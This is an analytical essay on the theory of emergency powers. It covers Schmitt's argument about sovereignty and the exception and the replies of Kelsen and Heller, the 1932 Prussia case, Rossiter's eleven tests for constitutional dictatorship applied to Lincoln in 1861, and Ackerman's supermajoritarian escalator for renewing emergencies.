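In *Political Theology*, Schmitt turned from the powers of one president to the nature of legal authority. Kaiser traces the book to a constitutional conflict in Prussia around 1860, when the king wanted a larger army and the lower house of parliament refused to pay for it. A budget required the agreement of both, and the constitution had no rule for what should happen without one. A standard textbook, by Georg Meyer and Gerhard Anschütz, concluded that public law stopped there. Schmitt thought a lawyer should start there, and he opened the book with his answer: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception."

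The argument behind that sentence has four steps.

1. Legal norms can apply only in a normal situation.
2. No norm can specify in advance every emergency, or what officials will have to do to end it.
3. Someone must therefore decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it.
4. Whoever decides this is sovereign, and existing law does not limit the decision.

The first step holds in real chaos. Contract law works only if money is worth something and people can get to a court. But most emergencies are nothing like this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kaiser's example, governments suspended freedom of movement and assembly while the rest of the legal order carried on. When an official evacuates the town below the dam, theft from the empty houses is still a crime, and the owners need that law more than usual.

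Schmitt could reply that such cases are not exceptions in his sense. He wrote that a true exception involves unlimited authority and the suspension of the entire existing order, and that not every police measure or emergency decree counts. This reply preserves the first step but makes it apply to few cases. It also changes the meaning of "state of exception", which German lawyers of the 1920s used for the limited suspension of named rights under provisions like Article 48. Kaiser objects that Schmitt speculated about a total collapse and then used his conclusions to interpret that article.

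Almost everyone accepts the second step, including Locke. Schmitt ignored Locke's account of prerogative when he wrote that the exception had no place in Locke's constitutional doctrine. But a legislature can limit the response to an emergency without foreseeing the emergency itself. For example, it can forbid torture or make a power expire after six months. Schmitt partly conceded this when he wrote that mutual controls, a time limit or a list of powers would make the question of sovereignty less significant but would not eliminate it, a result many drafters of constitutions would accept.

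The third step combines the decision that an emergency exists with the decision about how to deal with it. The German preposition *über* in Schmitt's opening sentence covers both, and Strong thinks the ambiguity is deliberate, since for Schmitt neither decision makes sense without the other. The Romans kept the two decisions separate for nearly three centuries. The law can also specify who decides without specifying what they decide. Vinx calls such rules norms of competence and notes that modern legal systems contain many of them. Different bodies may decide whether to declare the emergency, how to use the powers, and whether to renew them, and a court may rule on the result.

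The fourth step does not follow, because "someone must decide" does not imply that one person must decide, or that he must do so without legal limit. Schmitt took the missing premise from Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist who made sovereignty a central concept of political theory. Bodin argued that a prince who needed to suspend a law should not have to consult a senate or the people first. If the prince needed his subjects' consent, they could in the end do without him, and sovereignty would pass back and forth between them, which Bodin found absurd. Schmitt admired him for reducing the matter to a simple either/or.

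The idea that supreme power can pass back and forth is less absurd than Bodin supposed. It did so between the consuls and the dictator in Rome, and it does so between governments and parliaments today. A more careful version of the argument is that if a court reviews the president, somebody must have authority over the court, and the chain has to stop somewhere. That is correct, but a final decision-maker can still be bound by rules. Nobody can overrule the referee in the last minute of a match, yet the referee still has no right to award a goal for reasons outside the rules. As Vinx puts it, people may have to accept that a final ruling binds them even though it is wrong, which is far from having a sovereign in the traditional sense.

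The fourth step also moves between power and right. For Schmitt, a person who is in fact able to suspend the law can be sovereign even if the constitution does not recognize him. Vinx points out that in many Western democracies nobody seems to have that ability. These countries plainly have legal orders, though they may be badly prepared for a catastrophe. He concludes that Schmitt's claim must be about legitimacy: law loses its claim to obedience once no sovereign guarantees the normal situation it needs. In a bitterly divided country, though, people disagree about what is normal. The sovereign has to side with some of them and suppress the rest, and Schmitt has not explained why those who are suppressed should obey.

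### Kelsen, Heller and the best reply for Schmitt

Schmitt's main target in the book was Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's constitution of 1920. Kelsen held that lawyers should understand the state as the legal order itself. An individual's act counts as an act of state only because some norm makes it one. On this view, a man who suspends all the law is not a sovereign, and he has only military force until some norm gives his orders legal effect. In his *Allgemeine Staatslehre* (1925), a general theory of the state, Kelsen added that people who insist that the state must live usually mean that it must live in the way they prefer.

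Schmitt replied that Kelsen had solved the problem of sovereignty by denying that it existed. He argued that a system of norms can't put itself into effect, and that Kelsen had excluded the question of who does so as a matter for sociology. This criticism is partly justified. Kelsen's theory shows that Schmitt had no right to call the sovereign's decision a legal one, but it gives little help to a judge who has to decide which of two rival governments is lawful. Kelsen also accepted that a successful revolution produces a new legal order, so under his theory, what a dictator enacts once he is firmly in control counts as law.

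Hermann Heller, a Social Democrat and public lawyer, agreed with Schmitt that Kelsen had left decisions out of his theory. But in *Die Souveränität* (Sovereignty, 1927), he argued that decisions and norms depend on each other. Soldiers and clerks obey a president's order because they recognise the office, and rules create the office. Heller therefore reversed Schmitt's formula, arguing that the sovereign is whoever decides on the normal condition through the constitution, and can decide on the exception only for that reason. In a democracy the sovereign is the people, organised by their constitution, and the president is one of their agents.

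Heller's account explains why Hindenburg's signature mattered and a general's would not have. It is less clear about limits, because Heller allowed that the sovereign might sometimes have to act against the letter of the law. He relied on ethical principles behind the law to restrain such acts, but a government in a hurry can easily ignore them.

David Dyzenhaus makes the related criticism that Schmitt treats law as a set of detailed rules, so that no law applies where there is no rule. Dyzenhaus builds his own theory on the view that law also contains principles about how officials must use their discretion, such as the duty to give reasons that a court can examine.

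The best reply on Schmitt's behalf is that somebody has to interpret the norms of competence, and a severe crisis is often a dispute over their interpretation. Schmitt asked who is competent to act when the legal system does not specify this. In a civil war, both sides may quote the constitution, and each may have judges who agree with it. One side eventually prevails, but the constitution's text does not determine which. Kelsen had no real answer to this argument, and Heller had only a partial one.

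Law can therefore fail to provide an answer. But Schmitt also needed the claim that it has failed whenever the person in power says so, and the reply does not support this. A lawyer who fears such a failure also has good reason to make the rules on competence as clear as possible, which is the liberal project that Schmitt thought futile.

### Whether Schmitt abandoned his own distinction

The political theorist John McCormick thinks Schmitt abandoned most of what was valuable in *Dictatorship* when he wrote *Political Theology*. In 1921 Schmitt had described an office whose holder receives his task from someone else and must give the power back. In his account a year later, one person decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, and Schmitt proposed no limit of time or task. He had also treated the constitution as worth restoring in *Dictatorship*, but in *Political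 Theology* he described ordinary legality as a mechanism "torpid by repetition" that real life breaks through in the exception.

McCormick attributes the change to Schmitt's fear of communism. The Bolsheviks practised sovereign dictatorship in the name of the proletariat, and Schmitt came to want a rival who could act in the name of the nation. The change begins in *Dictatorship* itself. According to *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2013), Schmitt starts the book by separating dictatorship from Caesarism, the rule of a popular strongman, but by the end he is already merging the two, rather cryptically.

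Strong disagrees. He reads one book as a theory of dictatorship and the other as a theory of the sovereignty that makes both kinds of dictatorship possible. He also thinks McCormick goes too far in seeing a step from conservatism towards fascism.

Schmitt's 1926 encyclopedia entry gives Strong some support. In it he still distinguished the two kinds of dictatorship and held that only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable while a constitution is in effect. He kept the label, but its meaning was changing. In the Jena lecture he had already described the president's power, as long as the promised statute was missing, as a remnant of the National Assembly's sovereign dictatorship, which is hard to reconcile with a limited commission. Kaiser offers a simpler explanation. She doubts that Schmitt ever had one theory of the exception, because he wrote as a historian in 1921, a speculative philosopher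 in 1922 and a practising lawyer in 1924.

### Who should guard the constitution

By 1931 Germany was living under emergency decrees, and Schmitt and Kelsen were arguing about who could decide whether a decree was constitutional. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt denied that a court could decide this. He argued that judges apply clear norms to past events, so they always act too late in politics. Where a constitutional clause is unclear, he thought, a court that fixes its meaning is legislating, and the parties will soon fight over the judges. He chose the president as guardian because the whole people elected him for seven years and he stood above the parties and interest groups that had paralysed the Reichstag.

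Kelsen replied within months in the essay "Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?" He argued that a constitution exists to limit power, so its guardian must not be one of the people most likely to exceed those limits. Article 48 made the president the most dangerous candidate, and Schmitt wanted to make him judge in his own case. The idea of a neutral head of state, he added, came from the defenders of nineteenth-century monarchy, and it fitted a politician elected with the help of parties even less well than a king. Kelsen also denied that there was a sharp line between judging and legislating, because every judge has some discretion and a constitutional court only has more of it.

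Kelsen had the stronger argument. Schmitt's worry about vague clauses was reasonable, and Kelsen, who shared it, wanted drafters to keep words such as "justice" out of any constitution that a court would enforce. But the worry justifies careful drafting rather than letting the president, who commanded the army, interpret the same vague clauses.

### Prussia before the Leipzig court

A test came the following year in Prussia, which contained about three-fifths of Germany's population and whose police were among the last large forces in Social Democratic hands. The Prussian government had lost its majority at an election in April 1932 and stayed on as a caretaker because no other coalition could form. On 20 July the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a decree from Hindenburg to remove the leading ministers and make himself commissioner for Prussia. He said the ministers had failed to keep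 order and pointed to Altona, where eighteen people had died three days earlier after a Nazi march through a Communist district.

The decree relied on two paragraphs of Article 48. The first let the president compel a state that had failed in its duties to the Reich (the national state) to fulfil them, and the second gave him general emergency powers. Prussia, joined by Bavaria and Baden, took the case to the Staatsgerichtshof in Leipzig, the court for disputes between the Reich and the states. Schmitt was one of the lawyers for the Reich. Anschütz, the textbook author, appeared for Prussia, and Heller represented the Social Democrats in the Prussian parliament.

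Schmitt's side maintained that the president had the authority to judge how great the danger was. Heller said the emergency was a pretext. Papen had lifted a ban on the Nazi stormtroopers in June in return for Hitler's toleration of his government, and blamed Prussia for the violence that followed.

The court ruled partly for each side on 25 October. It found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the first paragraph did not apply. But public order had been in danger, so the second paragraph allowed the president to transfer the ministers' powers temporarily to a commissioner. He could not dismiss the ministers or take away their right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states. In practice, the ministers kept their titles, but Papen still controlled the police.

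Dyzenhaus, who reconstructs the case in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1997), criticises the judges for leaving the president's discretion almost unexamined even though they had evidence about Papen's motives. That criticism fits the second half of the judgment well. In the first half, however, the court examined the facts and ruled against the government during the emergency itself, which one would not expect from Schmitt's account of judges who always come too late.

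Later events partly support each side. The government ignored the spirit of the ruling without consequence, as a follower of Schmitt would predict. When Hitler took office on 30 January 1933, Hermann Göring gained control of the Prussian police, because Papen had already removed the people who might have refused to hand it over. But on 6 February Hindenburg signed another decree to take away the rights that the court had left to the ministers, which he would not have needed to do if he had really stood above the law.

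### Schmitt and the Nazi regime

Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before 1933. Schwab's case for him rests on *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), in which Schmitt attacked the view that any party with enough seats could lawfully do anything, even abolish the constitution. Such a party could then legally stop its rivals from gaining power. Schmitt therefore wanted to deny parties such as the Nazis and the Communists an equal chance to compete for office, and looked to Hindenburg to save the state. Vinx is more doubtful, and finds it hard to distinguish Schmitt's defence of the constitution in these years from a plea for a more authoritarian one.

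Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933 and soon held leading positions in the legal profession. In the preface to the second edition of *Political Theology*, he wrote that he had cut only a few inessential passages. Schwab noticed that the cuts included favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a former friend who was Jewish. Schmitt also took an active part in the campaign to rid German law of Jewish influence. In 1936 rivals who thought him an opportunist drove him from his party posts, but he kept his chair in Berlin until 1945. The Allies detained and questioned him after the war but did not charge him. He never repented or held another academic post.

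Schmitt's best-known service to the regime was a short article of August 1934, "The Führer Protects the Law". Between 30 June and 2 July, on Hitler's orders, the SS and the secret police had killed at least eighty-five people without trial. They included Ernst Röhm, the head of the stormtroopers, and Kurt von Schleicher, Papen's successor as chancellor, whose circle Schmitt had advised in 1932. Schmitt wrote that a true leader is always also a judge. He argued that Hitler had created law directly in the moment of danger, so the killings were an act of justice and answerable to no court.

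Scholars disagree about how Schmitt's later conduct relates to his earlier work. Schwab attributes the conduct to a belief that one must support the legally constituted authority, and regrets that readers judge the Weimar writings by what came later. Vinx thinks there is a strong case that Schmitt's hostility to liberal law and his fervent antisemitism disposed him to support Hitler.

The record does not refute the first two steps of the argument. Legislators cannot foresee every danger, whoever points it out, and Schmitt's early warning about Article 48 turned out to be right. Nor can readers simply infer the theory from the 1934 article. If Schmitt was as opportunistic as Kaiser believes, he would have found a way to justify the killings whatever he had written before.

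Still, Schmitt had to change strikingly little. In *Political Theology* (1922) he had written that in the exception the decision becomes free of every norm yet remains a matter of law. A reader who accepts this has no ground for calling any emergency killing unlawful, because no norm remains for it to break. *Dictatorship* (1921) does supply a ground, since by its test Hitler was using emergency powers to destroy the constitution that had granted them, and no commission could authorize that. The record therefore counts much more heavily against *Political Theology* than against *Dictatorship*.

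On 3 July 1934, a month before Schmitt's article appeared, Hitler's cabinet passed a one-sentence statute declaring the killings lawful as the self-defence of the state, without relying on reasoning like his.

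## Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship and its eleven tests

Schmitt distinguished the dictator who holds a commission from the one who makes a new constitution, but gave no rules for judging whether a commissarial dictator had kept to his commission. Rossiter tried to supply such rules in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He called Schmitt's 1921 book trail-blazing, but complained that it grouped the Roman dictator and Abraham Lincoln with assorted generals and commissioners, and so never clearly distinguished constitutional dictatorship from the rule of an ambitious Caesar.

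Like Machiavelli and Locke, Rossiter began from the weakness of ordinary government in a crisis. He concluded that the government must temporarily have more power and the people fewer rights, and that this change should only be used to end the crisis and restore normal times. He thought every free state had some way of making this change, and that any state without one fell in its first real crisis.

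The claim that democracies need dictatorship is alarming if dictatorship means courts-martial, but close to trivial if it means price controls. Rossiter admitted that "constitutional dictatorship" was a "rag-bag phrase". He used it for military courts, but his examples of lost liberty also include a barkeeper who, in 1944, was not allowed to charge more for whisky than he had in 1942. In his preface to the 1963 edition, Rossiter wrote that if he were starting again he would probably reserve the term for martial law and the state of siege.

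Rossiter drew his evidence from Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States were still democracies in 1948, which shows that a democracy can survive governing by emergency powers. But all four countries used such powers, and without a democracy that did not use them for comparison, he could not show that they were indispensable. Weimar fell in 1933, and the French Third Republic fell in 1940, when its parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain after defeat by Germany. Rossiter thought Article 48 had contributed heavily to Weimar's destruction, and he condemned French governments of the 1930s for ruling by decree without real need.

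### Four countries and three forms

Each country had a characteristic emergency institution. Germany had Article 48. France had the state of siege, which parliament declared for a fixed period and the executive then used. In Britain the cabinet governed through very broad statutes, such as the Defence of the Realm Acts of the First World War. The United States had the presidency, and how it worked in a crisis depended heavily on who held the office. It hardly served as an emergency institution under James Buchanan, who believed he had no right to force a state to stay in the Union.

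Rossiter trusted cabinets more than presidents with emergency power, because a cabinet and its parliament normally agree, while a president may face a hostile Congress. But he observed that a legislature with a disciplined governing majority can't be relied on to decide independently whether an emergency exists. The agreement that makes a cabinet effective therefore also weakens parliament as a check on it.

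Rossiter found three forms of crisis government in these countries. Executive dictatorship deals with sudden violence, especially rebellion, through martial law or a state of siege. It requires no new laws, so the legislature only supervises, if it can meet.

In a legislative dictatorship, the executive makes laws, mainly to deal with economic crises. Its authority may come from the constitution, a standing statute, or an enabling act that the legislature passes for one crisis, as the American Congress did in 1933. Czechoslovakia's constitution before 1939 contained a version with more safeguards. A joint committee of twenty-four legislators could issue urgent decrees, but only if the cabinet recommended them and the president approved, and both the courts and the legislature could review the decrees.

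War government combines the other two forms and adds whatever else a total war requires, including conscription, very heavy taxes, control of industry and sometimes postponed elections.

A decree on banking or wages can easily stay in force unnoticed after the crisis is over, whereas everyone can see whether the soldiers have gone home.

### The eleven tests

Rossiter ended the book with eleven tests for judging any use of emergency power. The table keeps his numbering but groups the tests by the five working parts.

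| Working part | No. | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 1 | Emergency rule begins only if the state and its constitutional order need it to survive. |
| Declaration | 2 | The people who will hold the power never decide that it should begin. |
| Appointment | 7 | Those who govern represent every group of citizens that wants to preserve the constitution. |
| Scope | 4 | Every use of power, and every change in how the government works, has a basis in the constitution or the law. |
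| Scope | 5 | The government invades no right and alters no procedure more than the crisis strictly requires. |
| Scope | 6 | Its measures are temporary in character and effect. |
| Ending | 3 | Specific arrangements for ending it exist from the start. |
| Ending | 9 | The people who hold the power never decide when it should end. |
| Ending | 10 | It does not outlast the crisis. |
| Ending | 11 | Government then returns as completely as possible to its earlier condition. |
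| Later judgement | 8 | Officials remain answerable for everything they did. |

Tests 2 and 9 matter most because they require someone other than the holder of emergency power to decide when it begins and ends. Most of the other tests depend on a judgement of fact, such as how grave the danger is, how much power it requires, or whether it has passed. The holder usually knows most about these questions but has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and whoever decides when the power begins and ends can correct him.

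Rossiter took test 2 from Rome, where the consul named another man dictator, and conceded that modern governments often fail it. The American president could bring almost all his emergency powers into effect by declaring an emergency on his own. The political scientist Carl Friedrich suggested that there might have been no crisis in 1933 if Franklin Roosevelt had had to appoint someone else to wield the powers he asked for, and Rossiter repeated the remark with approval. The remark overstates the case, since banks across the country had already shut, but a president who will wield emergency powers himself does have an incentive to declare an emergency.

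The tests can also conflict. Under test 4, the law should provide for emergency powers in advance, but this makes them easier to use and so makes test 1 harder to meet. German governments invoked Article 48 about 250 times in thirteen years. As a compromise, Rossiter proposed that every constitutional state should provide for martial law, and that each should decide how much more to write down according to its needs and the strength of its democracy.

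### Lincoln, April to July 1861

Rossiter thought Lincoln's first weeks of war were the best example of constitutional dictatorship in any democracy, so they are a good case for his own tests.

The Civil War began on 12 April 1861, when Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter. Congress was not sitting, so on 15 April Lincoln summoned it for 4 July. He also called out 75,000 militia that day. In the eleven weeks before Congress met, he blockaded the southern ports and ordered large increases in the army and navy. He had the Treasury advance two million dollars to three private citizens in New York to pay for military needs, because he distrusted some of the government's staff. He also authorised the army's commander to suspend habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court examine his detention, along the route between Philadelphia and Washington. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that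 the president had no such power, and Lincoln ignored him.

Test 1 is met, because seven states had seceded and war had begun, so the Union needed some emergency action. Test 2 fails, because Lincoln appointed himself. Rossiter excused this by saying that Lincoln had no alternative. But in his chapter on the war, Rossiter calls the delay in summoning Congress "rather arbitrary" and explains it as a decision to crush the rebellion quickly without an unpredictable Congress in the way. An earlier session would have been difficult, since travel was slow and some states had not yet elected their representatives. Still, it is much less clear that Lincoln had to act alone in June than in April.

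Lincoln also fails test 7 if it concerns who holds office. He had won just under 40 per cent of the popular vote, and the northern Democrats had no formal share in his decisions. For cases where one person rules, Rossiter softened the test into a duty to govern impartially for all loyal citizens, and admitted that it then became little more than "a pious hope".

The tests of scope give mixed results. Test 4 is not met because, although a statute of 1795 covered the call for militia, the constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Habeas corpus is a harder question, because the constitution allows its suspension in a rebellion without specifying who may order it. Most lawyers at the time thought only Congress could.

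Nobody can decide test 5, because that would require knowing how the war would have gone with milder measures. The first suspension of habeas corpus was a fairly narrow response to mobs in Baltimore attacking troops on their way to the capital. But on 2 July Lincoln extended it to the route between Washington and New York, and it is hard to see why that could not have waited two days for Congress. Test 6 is mostly met, since the blockade and the detentions were wartime measures and the new volunteers signed up for three years. The main permanent change, the freeing of slaves in rebel territory, came later in the war. Rossiter accepted such a step if the crisis required it and the people or their representatives then approved it.

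As for the ending, Lincoln met test 3 halfway. His first proclamation set the date on which Congress would meet, which limited his time alone, but neither the blockade nor the suspension of habeas corpus had an end date. He failed test 9, since he chose the date himself, and his new powers survived almost intact after Congress assembled. Nobody can apply tests 10 and 11 to these eleven weeks, because the war lasted almost four more years. In the long run, test 11 may be impossible to pass. Rossiter wrote that no constitutional government had ever used emergency powers without some permanent growth in the power of the state, and the test's words "as completely as possible" allow a great deal of it.

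Lincoln largely met test 8. He explained most of his measures to Congress on 4 July 1861, and it approved his military orders in August. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade in 1863, and voters re-elected him in 1864. But he gave no proper account of the two million dollars until May 1862, and Congress did not approve the suspension of habeas corpus until March 1863. Congress could also hardly have refused to approve the military orders, because the armies were already in the field by then.

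Lincoln, the dictator Rossiter most admired, therefore failed both of the tests that bar a dictator from deciding when the dictatorship begins and ends, as well as the test of legality, which Rossiter called a criterion of cardinal importance. Rossiter accepted that no real case would pass all eleven tests, but he also wrote that to disregard any one of them completely was to disregard the theory, and Lincoln completely disregarded test 2. Either Lincoln was not a constitutional dictator, or something outside the tests made him one. Rossiter's account of the war suggests the second answer. He stressed that the army made no more than 25,000 arrests of this kind during the war, that newspapers abused the president almost without restraint, and that elections took place on time. Lincoln's moderation and the public's habits explain much of this, and no rule guaranteed either.

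### Standards without an enforcer

Rossiter addressed the criteria to citizens, who he thought should learn to demand that their governments meet them. He named no body to apply them. He thought that executives usually ask for more power than they need, and that courts can do little about it. After the crisis, he expected judges, legislators and voters to accept a plea of necessity almost every time. He relied on the legislature to turn the criteria into real limits. He wanted it to stay in session during any long emergency and to make those who asked for power prove that they needed it.

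Tests 2, 3 and 9 avoid this problem because they concern procedure, so a legislature can write them into law and anyone can check whether the government has complied. Under Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920, for example, emergency measures were valid for only a month. Rossiter proposed something similar for the United States. The president could declare an emergency provisionally, Congress would have to vote on it immediately, and only Congress could declare it over. Courts can also partly enforce tests 4 and 8, though usually late.

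The remaining tests are matters of judgement, but they are still useful because they give a president's critics questions to ask. Even a supporter who would never call him a tyrant may be willing to ask why a measure has no end date. Such questions place some restraint on a government worried about its reputation, but very little on a popular leader whose voters don't object, as the northern public mostly didn't in 1861.

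A bigger problem is that Rossiter's own reforms conflict. He wanted Congress to control declared emergencies, but he also wanted to leave "intact and untrammeled" the president's inherent emergency power, which Lincoln had used without any statute. A president who lost the vote in Congress could then act anyway and cite Lincoln. The reviewer in The Spectator (1948) thought the argument needlessly complicated to English eyes, and found the proposal to make emergency power more constitutional hard to reconcile with the proposal to make it more dictatorial. Rossiter had anticipated this objection and replied that defining a power in law need not weaken it. That is true of a power to seize a coal mine during a strike, but not of the inherent power, which he valued because nobody had defined it.

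### A crisis that does not end

Tests 3, 10 and 11 all assume that a crisis ends. In 1948 Rossiter already feared that in the atomic age the use of emergency powers "may well become the rule and not the exception". That would undermine the idea of constitutional dictatorship as well as its practice, because he had distinguished it from Hitler's dictatorship chiefly on the ground that it was temporary. Atomic weapons also make the tests for starting emergency rule harder to apply. An attack might leave no time for a separate body to declare an emergency, and the threat lasts as long as an enemy has the weapons.

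Rossiter returned to the subject in "Constitutional Dictatorship in the Atomic Age", an article in The Review of Politics (1949). He asked who would make the decisions for defence and survival, and how much liberty would be left. *Managing Armageddon* (Funigiello, 2011), a study of the Truman administration's planning for atomic war, opens with these questions. Rossiter's answer relied little on legal design. He wrote that "political maturity, not paper" had made the American system work and would have to save it. That fits what he had found in Lincoln, but it also means that the eleven tests, as written rules, could not be enough on their own.

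In the 1963 preface, Rossiter wrote that the book paid too much attention to the law of crisis government and too little to its sociology and psychology. He believed even more firmly than in 1948 that the future of democracy might depend on how well its leaders used autocratic powers to defend it. He referred readers worried about atomic war to his articles, which he said also needed rewriting.

The atomic war never came, and the United States did not settle into martial law, but its presidents did gain a narrower standing power. A president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress or declaring an emergency, and keeps that authority after a crisis passes.

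Terrorism raised the same difficulty of knowing when an emergency ends. William Quirk, who introduced a new edition of Rossiter's book in November 2001, pointed out that a government cannot meet most of the criteria in an open-ended emergency, and that officials had told Americans to expect one. He wanted Congress to sit continuously and turn the criteria into effective limits, but he did not reject emergency powers.

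### Many small dictatorships

American writers have since returned to the book mainly because of the presidency. The title of Rudenstine's *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency* (2013) links Rossiter's Roman model to the "imperial presidency", the usual term for a presidency that has outgrown its constitutional limits. The model is a poor justification for such a presidency because it did not let a dictator appoint himself.

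Levinson and Balkin's (2010) article, also titled *Constitutional Dictatorship*, describes how far American practice has moved from that rule. The president announces a crisis and asks Congress for new powers. Congress grants them by statute and rarely repeals them, so they remain available to later presidents, who sometimes use them for very different purposes. Because Congress has already granted discretion that courts can hardly review, the president seldom needs to claim a right to break the law, as Lincoln nearly did.

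This pattern exposes a weakness in test 4. Rossiter thought that a legal basis would keep emergency power constitutional, but after decades of accumulated statutes a president can find a legal basis for almost anything. For example, when the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the White House justified the killing partly by the president's powers as commander in chief and partly by a 2002 law that had authorised the war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

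A few days after the killing, Levinson (2020), in *"Constitutional Dictatorship" and the Iron Cage of the U.S. Constitution*, called Rossiter's book the most important on the American political system in the past seventy years. He took from it the warning that very little restrains a president in declaring emergencies. According to *A Republic If We Can Keep It*, a review of a later book by Levinson and Balkin, Levinson sees a presidential dictatorship arriving as Congress breaks down. Balkin is less alarmed. For him, the sign of a constitutional crisis is that politicians stop promising to obey the law and the courts, and he did not think the country had reached that point. A president who had accumulated enough statutory powers could keep that promise and still do most of what Levinson fears.

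Levinson and Balkin also question Rossiter's picture of a single dictator. They define constitutional dictatorship as a system that lets a person or institution make binding rules and apply them to particular cases without timely legal checks. The definition mentions neither an emergency nor a time limit. It covers what they call "distributed dictatorships", in which many officials and agencies each hold unreviewable power in their own field. Their examples are the Federal Reserve in the 2008 financial crisis and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which can impose quarantines.

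Calling a central bank a dictatorship exaggerates its power, since it cannot arrest anyone. Dividing power among agencies also provides some limit, because none of them has enough to take over the state. But Rossiter's tests fit such agencies badly. Tests 2 and 9 require someone other than the holder of emergency power to decide when it begins and ends, and a standing power has no beginning or end to decide on. An agency can use it in a crisis and keep it afterwards.

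The word "timely" is important to the definition, as the CDC's eviction ban later showed. In September 2020 the agency banned many evictions across the country to slow the spread of COVID-19. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, ruling that the agency had probably exceeded its powers, so the legal check worked, but it took almost a year.

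## Ackerman's emergency constitution: renewals that need ever larger majorities

Rossiter wanted someone other than the holder of emergency power to decide when it ends, but he relied on the legislature, where the government's party often has the majority. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed gradually giving that decision to the minority. Under his "supermajoritarian escalator", each renewal of an emergency would need a larger share of the votes than the one before, until about a fifth of the members of either chamber could end the emergency.

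Ackerman admired the Roman rule that a consul could not name himself dictator, but he did not want to copy it. Modern countries choose seasoned politicians to lead them, and he thought it would be odd to replace a leader like Churchill with a stand-in just as a crisis began. In his scheme the president both declares the emergency and uses the emergency powers, which fails Rossiter's second test, though only for a week or two.

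### The timetable

The president may declare an emergency only after a terrorist attack that kills large numbers of people and threatens to lead to more. On the president's authority alone, the emergency lasts one week if the legislature is sitting and at most two if it is not. It then lapses unless a majority votes to continue it for two months (Ackerman would also accept three). The next two-month extension needs 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

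For the American Congress, the numbers are as follows if every member votes.

| Vote | Share needed | House: votes to continue | House: votes to end | Senate: votes to continue | Senate: votes to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 218 | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 60% | 261 | 175 | 60 | 41 |
| Third | 70% | 305 | 131 | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 348 | 88 | 80 | 21 |

At the first vote, the vice-president could break a 50–50 tie in the Senate. In Ackerman's illustration, an extension fails because the Senate alone votes it down, so a minority can block an extension in just one chamber. From the fourth vote onwards, 88 representatives or 21 senators can end an emergency even if everyone else in Congress wants to extend it.

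If a president loses a vote, a new emergency would at first need the same share of votes that the old one had reached, rather than a bare majority. The requirement would then fall by one step every two months. A new emergency would also need a new attack.

### When support falls from 90 to 66 per cent

Suppose terrorists attack on 1 January while the legislature is sitting, and the president declares an emergency that day. On 8 January, 90 per cent of each chamber votes to continue it, far more than the rule requires. On 8 March support is down to 72 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent now required, so the emergency runs until 8 May. By then support has fallen to 66 per cent, a vote of 287 to 148 in the House, but the rule requires 70. The emergency ends that day, a little over four months after the attack.

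The same 66 per cent would have been enough in March. If support had stayed at 72 per cent, the emergency would have lasted until 8 July, when the requirement reached 80 per cent. At a steady 90 per cent, it would never have ended. Ackerman accepted this because he thought a divided modern society could sustain such agreement only if the attacks continued.

Whether 8 May is the right day to end the emergency depends on facts that may not be known at the time. If the rest of the terrorist group is already in prison, the emergency has gone on too long and innocent people have suffered for it. If a second cell is still at work, 148 representatives have just removed a power that might have stopped it. A higher threshold makes an emergency less likely to last too long but more likely to end too early.

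Ackerman was more willing to risk ending an emergency too soon than too late, because the police keep their ordinary powers when it ends and can still arrest anyone they have evidence against. The longer an emergency lasts, the more it harms the people in detention and the more the public gets used to it. But he rejected a fixed deadline like Poland's, where the president can declare an emergency for ninety days and parliament can extend it once, for sixty. If the danger is still real on day 151, the government has to give up its emergency powers or break the law. The escalator lets an overwhelming majority extend the emergency. Ackerman said that anyone who found his timetable too fast could lengthen the periods or lower the final threshold.

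Giving a minority a veto means that twenty-one senators could demand something unrelated to terrorism in exchange for their votes. It seems more likely that senators would be too reluctant to use the veto, since few politicians want to have ended an emergency shortly before another attack. Ackerman answered that sceptics can vote for the emergency early on, when it will pass anyway, and so earn the credibility to oppose it later.

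Ackerman also offered some evidence that enough sceptics exist. In the Congress of 2001–02, 115 representatives sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 per cent of the fifteen issues it scored, more than the 88 needed to block a renewal at the last stage. But voting for civil liberties on an ordinary bill is easier than voting to release terrorism suspects. Only 66 members voted against the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, when the House passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

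### Reassurance and the scope of the power

Most emergency provisions are designed for crises in which the state itself might fall. Limiting the government in such a crisis seems reckless, because nobody knows which powers it will need. Article 16 of the French constitution therefore lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require.

Ackerman denied that terrorism threatens an established democracy in this way. Even an attack that destroyed much of Washington would not put al-Qaeda in government, because it has no police force or administration to replace the old one. The surviving officials would go on governing, but the public would have lost confidence that the state can protect people. In his view, the purpose of emergency power is to restore that confidence. The government must show that it is in control and is taking effective steps against a second attack.

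Reassurance justifies much less power than survival does. The need for reassurance fades, whereas a war for survival may not, so the power can be brief. Reassurance also gives the government no reason to change the basic laws on the legislature, the courts and the executive, or to censor anyone. Ackerman would consider postponing an election, but only once, for six months, and with 80 per cent support. He also wanted different rules for different dangers. Canada's Emergencies Act, for example, requires parliament to renew a public order emergency every 30 days and a war emergency every 120. He left open whether the escalator would suit a real war.

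Ackerman insisted on an actual attack for the same purpose. Security services always report serious threats, and do so in secret, so a president who needed only a "clear and present danger" could always find one. He had in mind India, where Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975 after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing, although nobody had attacked the country.

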